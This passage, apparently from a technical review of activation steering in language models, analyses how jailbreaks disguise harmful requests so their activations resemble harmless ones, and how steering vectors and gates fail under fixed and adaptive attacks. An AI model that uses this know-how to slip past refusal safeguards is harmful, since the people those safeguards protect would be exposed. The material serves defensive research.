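To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activation at each prompt's last token, at layer 20, along the two directions in which activations vary most. Disguising a harmful request moved its activation markedly towards those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply in the region near harmless requests will therefore make it comply with disguised requests too. In the theory's terms, the correct response to activations in that region changes from compliance in training to refusal under attack.

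Such a plot shows only two of thousands of directions, so activations that overlap in it may be far apart along another. The plots in *Steering Externalities* are an example of how this can mislead. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful prompts across a line into the harmless region, and the JSON vector moved 58%. Yet on a separate set of harmful requests, the compliance vector cut refusals from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83%. (A different judge put the unsteered refusal rate at 25%, but also found little change from the JSON vector.) Xiong and colleagues call the plots qualitative.

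Steering can do this damage even if disguised requests don't look exactly like harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0. Plain harmful requests score 5, while suspicious-sounding harmless requests and disguised harmful ones both score 1. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The model now answers both the harmless requests and the disguised harmful ones, which score −1, but still refuses the plain harmful ones, which score 3. Testing only plain harmful requests would miss the problem because their scores started so far above the threshold. Using them as protective examples would also help little, since the model already refuses them.

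Li and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, then compared each steering vector with it. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. Under one template, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models, though each correlation was computed from only nine vectors. Qwen 3B showed no such relation.

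Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector typically reduced the vector's effect on safety by only 15% to 25%. The whole effect would have disappeared if refusal depended only on that direction, so Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The cosine similarity is still useful for spotting a dangerous vector, but subtracting the refusal direction won't make the vector safe.

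### Concept shift, missing support or too limited a class

A disguised harmful request is a different prompt from any harmless one, and the right response to it was always refusal, so it isn't a case of concept shift over prompts. At the steered layer, concept shift arises only if disguised and harmless requests produce the same activations.

Extending the invented example shows another possible problem. Suppose each activation has a second number, so that harmless requests are at (1, 0) and disguised ones are at (1, 4). If the later layers use only the first number, a constant vector shifts both scores equally and gives the wrong result for one kind of request. The joint error λ* is then large. But a map that subtracts 2 from the score and adds half of the second number gives the correct result for both, with scores of −1 for the harmless requests and 1 for the disguised ones.

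Support can also be missing. If the second number was 0 for every training prompt, both interventions fit the training data equally well, and the developer had no reason to prefer the one that works. If the disguised requests also had a second number of 0, no intervention that uses only this layer's activation could distinguish them from the harmless ones.

Three measurements would distinguish these cases:

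| Explanation | Can a classifier separate disguised harmful activations from harmless ones? | Does some constant vector work once training includes disguised requests? | Does some map that depends on the activation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift at the steered layer | No | No | No |
| Missing support alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large λ* for constant vectors | Yes | No | Yes |

Nobody seems to have made all three measurements on the same model and attacks, but several studies provide evidence on the first. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful requests in a dataset that included attacks, and their accuracy ranged from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. That makes complete overlap unlikely for those attacks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models and found that a classifier on prompt activations detected plain requests and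 one kind of automatic rewriting but missed other attacks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that some disguises, but not all, made harmful prompts look safe to the model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Align in Depth* that harmful and harmless content become harder to separate in the activations as a harmful reply gets longer. So a classifier that works at the end of the prompt could fail halfway through the reply.

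A model may also fail to refuse even when its activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal in most models, but some attacks worked without weakening it much. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, and it suggests that certain attacks suppress refusal even when the model represents the prompt as harmful. The activation would then contain the information needed to refuse, but later layers would fail to use it.

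The evidence on retraining is mixed. Xiong and colleagues built another constant vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 harmless prompts with compliant replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. Attack success was 5% on plain requests and 76% under their strongest attack, close to the unsteered model's 4% and 73%. The added harmful prompts may have fixed the missing support, or the vector may have had little effect of any kind, since it also removed only one needless refusal in 100. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, a similar addition to the training data didn't protect the difference in means. Neither study added disguised requests, which are needed according to the table.

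Goyal and Daumé's results also give an upper bound on λ*. On their main test set, unsteered Llama 8B needlessly refused 16% of harmless requests and gave unsafe responses to 45% of the jailbreaks. The zero vector therefore has a total error of 61%, so λ* is at most 61%. The difference in means has a total error of 81% (8% plus 73%). This is 20 points higher than the error without steering, so even a large λ* can't fully explain it.

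### Steering towards refusal

In other experiments, steering made models more resistant to jailbreaks. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added a constant refusal vector to three models and tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B resisted every attack, and Gemma-2-9B resisted 99.4%. The vector's effect transferred to disguised requests.

The effects of steering also extended to harmless prompts. The share of safe but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model answered fell from 92% to 4% on Llama and from 82% to 6% on Gemma. Qwen still answered 72% of them, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%.

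Sheng and colleagues' method replaces the constant vector with a matrix that multiplies the activation. They fit the matrix to add almost nothing on harmless prompts and the refusal vector on harmful ones. The table shows the sum of the two kinds of error on Llama.

| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that succeed | Safe prompts not answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 8% | 60% |
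| Constant refusal vector | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Jailbreak Antidote (calibrated vector) | 23% | 15% | 38% |
| AlphaSteer (matrix) | 8% | 9% | 17% |

A large λ* for constant vectors would produce this pattern, though a better constant vector than those in the table may exist. The matrix could succeed only because the activations still distinguished most disguised requests from safe prompts, which is further evidence against complete overlap. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) analysed 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and found that linear features alone didn't explain which ones succeeded, which is another reason to doubt that one direction is enough.

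Goyal and Daumé respond to such results by arguing that a method tuned on known jailbreaks may not generalise to new ones. The same argument applies to *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where steering only on suspected harmful prompts cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 96.3% to 4.0%.

### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak tests use only 25 different jailbreaks. If a steered model resisted all 25, and they were a random sample of the jailbreaks people use, up to 11% of all the jailbreaks people use could still work (with 95% confidence). But attackers don't choose jailbreaks at random, and they need only one that works.

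An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the steered model itself. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Its method trains a classifier on activations and corrects any activation the classifier labels unsafe. The training data came from nine fixed attacks, and the test used the same nine attacks on new harmful requests. The adaptive attack was used only in testing. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attacks, then that of the adaptive attack.

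| Model | Unsteered | Constant vector | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70% | 19.0% / 62% | 0.0% / 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74% | 51.3% / 78% | 0.8% / 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% / 72% | 6.5% / 70% | 1.3% / 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62% | 19.1% / 58% | 0.7% / 25% |

Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against the four models steered with BarrierSteer, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 2% to 53% of requests. On Gemma, the result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Unsteered models can also resist fixed attacks but remain vulnerable to the adaptive one. Among them, Llama-2-7B had by far the lowest attack success rate for fixed attacks and nearly the highest for the adaptive attack.

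Tran and colleagues' constant vector had almost no effect in these tests, while Sheng and colleagues' vector stopped nearly every attack. One likely reason is that the constant vector was weaker. It raised needless refusals on Gemma only from 28% to 31%, whereas Sheng and colleagues' vector made Gemma refuse nearly everything. A steered model's attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its rate of needless refusals.

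Developers need to run attack tests on the steered model even if they have already tested the unsteered one. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues implies that steering can put the model into states that no test of the unsteered model would have reached. A developer who changes the vector, the layer or α needs to run the attacks again.

Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on how often attackers can succeed. The 2% on Llama-2-7B is the success rate of one attack method, and a different method or a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

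## Experiments with methods that limit or adapt steering to the input

Most of the vectors in the attack tests added the same shift to every activation, whether or not the input resembled the training prompts. Several methods vary the shift or choose the training data more carefully. They address different causes of failure in the theory: missing support, a class of interventions too limited for the task, a large divergence, and inputs that shouldn't be steered.

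### Limiting steering to familiar activations

The support rule of Rodríguez and colleagues changes a coordinate only if its value lies within the range observed for the unwanted behaviour. They tested the rule by reducing toxicity on Gemma2-2B with ranges that varied from the middle 20% of the observed values to no limit. They also measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and accepted an increase of at most one point. Within that limit, their affine map reduced toxicity most when it used the whole observed range. Removing the rule raised perplexity further.

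Steering still made the model perform worse on general text and questions with the rule in place. In the main toxicity test on the same model, the affine map raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.98 to 14.79 and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 51.3%. The translation had slightly smaller effects (14.21 and 51.6%). An affine map of fixed strength normally takes no extra computation, because the developer can merge it into the model's weights. The range check prevents this merging, but it takes little computation itself.

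Since the rule treats each coordinate separately, it can steer some coordinates of an activation and not others. With 500 samples, a new value from the same distribution has a 2/501 chance of falling outside the observed range, so the rule skips about 16 of 4,096 coordinates even on an ordinary activation. On an unfamiliar one, it may skip the coordinates that matter for the behaviour. In the invented example from the first section, the unwanted activations had first numbers between −1 and 1 and second numbers between 0 and 2. For the unfamiliar activation (−4, 2), the rule leaves the first number unchanged and adds 1 to the second, giving (−4, 3), which doesn't produce the behaviour. The rule also can't detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar values.

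Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, adjust the strength instead. They use the difference in means as the vector and choose α for each token and layer as follows:

1. Reduce the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variance.
2. Measure how far the wanted activations lie from their own mean, relative to their spread in each direction, and find the distance that includes 95% of them.
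3. Use the largest α that keeps the steered activation within that distance. If no α does, use the one that brings it closest.

They compared this with contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and with MERA, which steers only when a linear score falls below a threshold. Their score is the share of wrong answers that steering corrected or, if negative, the share of right answers it made wrong. The table averages their results over six models.

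| Method | Score, one-token answers | Score, free text | Perplexity of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

Part of this gain may come from stronger steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the new method's average strength in free text ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.08 for contrastive activation addition. The fixed strengths were not tuned for each dataset, and on free-text refusal the constant vector with α = 1 did about as well (0.84 against 0.86) with lower perplexity. The new method also turned 49% of Qwen-2.5-7B's correct MMLU answers into wrong ones when Vogels and colleagues used it to try to improve the model's answers.

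They fitted the vector and the wanted distribution separately for each dataset, so these scores don't measure transfer to a new one. The invented example suggests what would happen. Suppose In-Distribution Steering accepts any activation within 1.5 of the wanted mean, (3, 2). It then steers the ordinary question at (−0.5, 1.5) with an α of about 1.5. No α brings the unfamiliar activation (−4, 2) within 1.5 of the mean, so the method uses the one that brings it closest, 2.1. It therefore steers this activation more strongly than the ordinary one, whereas the support rule would not steer it at all. The activation ends at (2.3, 4.1), which is enough to produce the behaviour, but its second number is higher than in any training activation.

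The distance check ignores the directions that the method discards, which account for 60% of the variance. A steered activation could be far from natural ones along those directions and still pass. Keeping more of these directions made steering worse in the paper's tests, probably because distances become unreliable when there are many dimensions and few samples.

### Different shifts for different groups

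A single constant vector may fail because activations on the unwanted side form several groups that need different shifts. Abdullaev and colleagues cluster the activations on each side and use optimal transport to decide which wanted clusters each unwanted cluster should move towards. This gives each unwanted cluster its own shift. They then move a new activation by a weighted mix of these shifts, giving nearby clusters more weight.

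One experiment tested how completely steering could override refusals in seven models. The clustered map succeeded on one to seven more of the 104 held-out prompts than the difference in means did, depending on the model. These prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Both methods lowered general benchmark scores by similar amounts (on Gemma2-9B, from 71 to about 52).

How much do the clusters add? Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that the displacements average out to the plain difference in means. If pᵢ is the share of unwanted activations in cluster i and Dᵢ is that cluster's displacement, then

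Σ pᵢDᵢ = v

whichever clusters the transport plan pairs up. The plan has to fill every wanted cluster in proportion to its size, so the average destination is the mean of the wanted activations. The average starting point is the mean of the unwanted ones, and the difference between those two means is v.

The clusters therefore matter only when the weights for an activation differ from the cluster sizes. Suppose 90% of the toxic training texts are insults that need a shift of 4, and 10% are threats that need a shift of 1. The difference in means is then 3.7. If half of the toxic text in deployment is threats, the constant vector overshoots every threat by 2.7, while a map that weights the clusters correctly for each activation still shifts both groups by the right amount. Clusters can handle this kind of covariate shift, between groups that are already in the training data.

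Clustered maps offer little benefit on inputs unlike any of the clusters. The weights depend on an activation's distance to each cluster, divided by its median distance to all of them. These ratios all approach 1 far from every cluster, so the weights approach the cluster sizes. The clustered map then reduces to the constant vector, by Makarov's identity.

In practice, the original method's weights stay close to the cluster sizes even on familiar text. Makarov ran the method on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B at two strengths and compared it with AcT's translation, which adds the difference in means at every layer. In all eight tests, the two methods were equivalent within the margins Makarov chose beforehand, 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

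Makarov then built a more selective map, which uses 32 clusters of individual tokens and sends each token mainly to the nearest clusters. At α = 3, the difference in means removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity. The selective map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the difference in means did on Gemma, and 51% to 61% less on Granite. The gain also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. At equal strength, the selective map produced somewhat higher perplexity. The difference in means needed a higher strength to match the selective map's toxicity, and its text was then slightly less fluent.

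Part of this gain may come from a better constant vector rather than from giving tokens different shifts, because a nearly constant map built from the same clusters also left 14% to 30% less toxicity than the difference in means.

Makarov also tested quantization, which shifts a model's activations slightly while the prompts stay the same. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, to save memory. With 8-bit and 4-bit weights, a selective map refitted on the quantized model still removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity. Using the full-precision model's map on the 4-bit model caused no statistically significant increase in toxicity. Based on the 95% confidence intervals, any increase was at most 14% of the toxicity left after steering with the difference in means. Developers may not need to recompute the map after quantizing.

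### Aligning training and deployment activations

When the divergence is large, a developer with unlabelled deployment prompts can try to make the two sets of activations look alike. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, do this for reasoning problems. They train a small network that reads the activation at one middle layer and adds a correction to it. Training minimises two quantities:

- the distance between the corrected activation on a training question and the model's activation when the prompt also includes a worked solution
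- the maximum mean discrepancy between corrected activations on training and deployment questions, which compares the similarity of activations within each set with their similarity across the two sets

The deployment questions do not need to come with answers. Yan and colleagues tested eight combinations of training and deployment datasets, covering formal logic, deduction puzzles, school mathematics and common sense. The table shows average accuracy across the eight combinations.

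| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | CoDA without the alignment term | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.6% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.2% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.7% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.7% |

Unlike most of the other tests in this section, this one measures transfer to different datasets. The alignment term adds over three points on each model, and without it CoDA does worse than a constant vector on two of the three models. Four of the eight combinations use the same 300 test questions, so the averages rest on less data than they seem to. The overhead is moderate. The network for the 12-billion-parameter model has 7.4 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a steering vector, and each new deployment requires its own training run.

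Yan and colleagues also checked whether the two sets of activations had mixed. In a two-dimensional projection, on average only 0.12% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours came from the other dataset before training, compared with 12.9% afterwards. Complete mixing of two equally large sets would give about 50%. After training, a classifier that assigned each activation to the dataset most of its neighbours came from would be wrong at most about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to an estimated divergence of at least 0.97 out of 2. CoDA's accuracy therefore improved without the HΔH bound becoming tight, although distances in such projections only roughly reflect distances between the original activations.

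### Why alignment can backfire

Alignment works only if the activations it brings together call for the same response. Yan and colleagues assume that the relation between questions and answers is the same or similar in both datasets. This assumption is reasonable for logic, where a valid deduction is valid in any dataset, but much less reasonable for refusal.

A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose a share p of the training prompts should be refused, against p′ of the deployment prompts, and the developer aligns the two sets of activations perfectly. Any rule that reads only these activations then refuses the same share r of both. It must get at least |r − p| of the training prompts wrong and at least |r − p′| of the deployment prompts, so

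e_train + e_deploy ≥ |p − p′|

Contrastive datasets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while perhaps 1% of a chatbot's traffic is harmful. With alignment, the error rates on the training and deployment prompts then add up to at least 49%. A rule that is perfect on the training prompts refuses half of the deployment prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Without alignment, the same rule might have worked well, because the harmless deployment prompts could have stayed among the harmless training prompts. The divergence would have been large only because the proportions of harmful prompts differed.

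Matching the proportions first avoids this failure, but alignment can still map harmful deployment prompts onto harmless training prompts, as in the construction by Chuang and colleagues. A developer could align harmful and harmless prompts separately, but that requires labels for the deployment prompts.

CoDA lowered accuracy in some cases. On Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on ProofWriter, a logic dataset, fell from 62.7% without steering to 57.5% or 58.0%, depending on the training dataset. Alignment isn't necessarily the cause, since a method that only adds examples from the training dataset to the prompt produced similar drops. The paper didn't test CoDA without the alignment term on this model.

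### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting gives more weight to training examples that are typical of deployment. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) also weights the examples unequally, but so that the map depends most on those that best express the concept.

Their weights come from influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. Dixon and colleagues write pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one with the concept and one without it, and estimate how much each training example would raise the probability of the first relative to the second. The calculation discounts changes that would also disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text, represented by 100 Wikipedia extracts. Each layer has its own set of weights.

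They applied the weights to LinEAS, which fits affine maps at all layers together, and trained it on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset. The main toxicity test appears to use prompts from the same dataset. The other two prompt collections are RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. The table gives the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic.

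| Model and method | Main test | RealToxicityPrompts | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 34.4% | 10.7% | 21.9% | 55.0% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 26.8% | 12.3% | 22.4% | 56.2% |
| LinEAS | 10.1% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 55.4% |

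In the main test, weighting cut the toxicity that remained with the unweighted maps by 81% on Gemma and 49% on Llama. On the other two prompt collections, the cut was only 12% to 17%, so most of the advantage of weighting disappeared, though both kinds of map still reduced toxicity.

The weights also did harm when Dixon and colleagues used them with AcT's affine map. In the toxicity experiment, Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 51.7% with the unweighted map but 27.6% with the weighted one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they tried to make Llama write about particular objects, the weighted map produced almost no mentions of them and made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text.

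The small gain on other prompts makes sense because the method uses no deployment inputs. Under covariate shift, if training and deployment inputs have the same support, an importance-weighted average over training examples equals the deployment average in expectation. No comparable result holds for influence weights, which would be the same for a children's tutor and a hospital chatbot. They could even increase the divergence between training and deployment inputs. For example, if the clearest examples of toxicity are all English insults, the weighting makes the training data narrower.

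Both kinds of weights reduce the effective sample size. Dixon and colleagues standardise the influence scores and make each weight proportional to e^(score/τ), so a low τ concentrates the weight on a few examples. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the effective sample size would be n·e^(−1/τ²), or about 740 out of 2,000 examples when τ = 1. Actual influence scores include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a few examples can dominate at a higher τ.

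### Fitting a vector to a few labelled deployment examples

Labelled examples from a new task can be used to choose a steering vector for that task directly, but a few examples can't determine all 4,096 numbers in the vector. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the choice to combinations of existing vectors. For reasoning tasks, it uses five vectors for personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness, and searches for the best five coefficients. The search rewards correcting a wrong answer, but gives a larger penalty for making a right answer wrong.

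The combined vector raised average accuracy over nine reasoning and safety tasks by 5.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.6 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 5.8 on Mistral-7B. Contrastive activation addition changed it by −1.6, −2.8 and +1.9 points, respectively. Other methods worked better on some tasks. On Qwen, for example, putting examples in the prompt reduced hallucination more than the combined vector did.

Restricting the class also tightens the guarantee. Five coefficients stored at 16 bits each take 80 bits, so with 250 labelled prompts the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' theorem falls from 9.5 for a full steering vector to 0.33. With 20 prompts the penalty would still exceed 1, so a developer would need a separate test set. However, the best combination of five vectors may be much worse than the best vector overall.

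### Deciding when to steer

A vector that reduces toxicity has no work to do on a recipe. A gate is a classifier that decides, for each input or token, whether and how strongly to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a gate, called DSAS, that developers can add to most existing steering methods. For toxicity, it works as follows:

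1. Collect toxic texts and a control set of texts that steering should leave unchanged.
2. Run the unsteered model on both, and average each text's activations over its tokens at every layer to be steered.
3. Reduce the averages to a small number of directions, because a linear classifier can separate a few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions by chance.
4. At each layer, train a logistic classifier to tell toxic from control texts. Its output, g(h), is a number between 0 and 1.
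5. During generation, apply the classifier to each token's activation h and steer in proportion to the output. With a constant vector, this gives h + g(h)αv.

If the gate value g(h) is 0.95 on an insult, the model gets nearly the full steering vector, whereas a value of 0.02 on a recipe hardly changes the activation. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the gate takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token at each layer, a tiny fraction of what the layer itself uses.

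Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS gives a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability than steering alone, and better results than three other methods that adapt steering to the input, including MERA and AlphaSteer. The number of parameters in AlphaSteer's matrix grows with the square of the activation's size, so AlphaSteer can overfit when data is scarce, while each DSAS gate has one weight per coordinate and a constant. The researchers also trained gates and steering maps together. Without a penalty for changing the control texts, every gate stayed close to 1, which amounts to ordinary steering.

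The gate itself faces two distribution shifts between training and use. It is trained on averages over whole texts but applied to single tokens, which vary more. It is also trained on unsteered activations, but in use, steering at earlier layers may already have changed its input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that if the earlier steering worked, the activation looks less toxic and the next gate steers less. Their results include this effect.

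The domain adaptation bounds apply to a gate without the assumptions needed for a steered model, because the gate is an ordinary linear classifier. Its VC dimension is known, and step 3 lowers it. If the developer keeps 20 directions, chosen on separate data, the sample-size term falls from 57 to about 4 with 250 prompts from each domain, and is about 0.8 with 10,000. The divergence can still be too large, however. If the gate was trained on online comments and is applied to chat messages, another classifier can probably tell the two apart easily, and the bound again rules nothing out.

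The gate can also fail on the same inputs as the vector, since both come from the same texts. If toxic Swahili produces a gate value of 0.1, the model gets a tenth of the intended steering, even if the vector would have worked well at full strength. A logistic gate's output doesn't reveal this failure because it depends only on the activation's signed distance from a boundary. An activation unlike any from the training texts can still get a value very close to 0 or 1. A gate is also likely to share the weaknesses that BarrierSteer showed under an adaptive attack and that Zhang and colleagues found in long replies.

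In their comparison, Vogels and colleagues unintentionally tested a gate on data other than the data used to set it. MERA steers only if an activation's score along v is below a threshold, and then raises the score to exactly that threshold. The researchers set the threshold on a dataset of spam messages and used it for every other dataset. It worked fairly well for one-token answers but failed on free-text refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the steered answers showed the wanted behaviour, and perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. Resetting the threshold for each dataset might have prevented this. The researchers attribute the failure to large shifts that accumulate from token to token, which can't happen in one-token answers.

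A developer can use logged deployment prompts as the control set, which trains the gate not to steer ordinary traffic, even if that traffic looks nothing like the original training texts. If 1% of those prompts are harmful, the gate learns from a few wrong labels, which usually has little effect. But when the harmful prompts are all of one unfamiliar kind, such as a new jailbreak, the gate may learn not to steer that kind.
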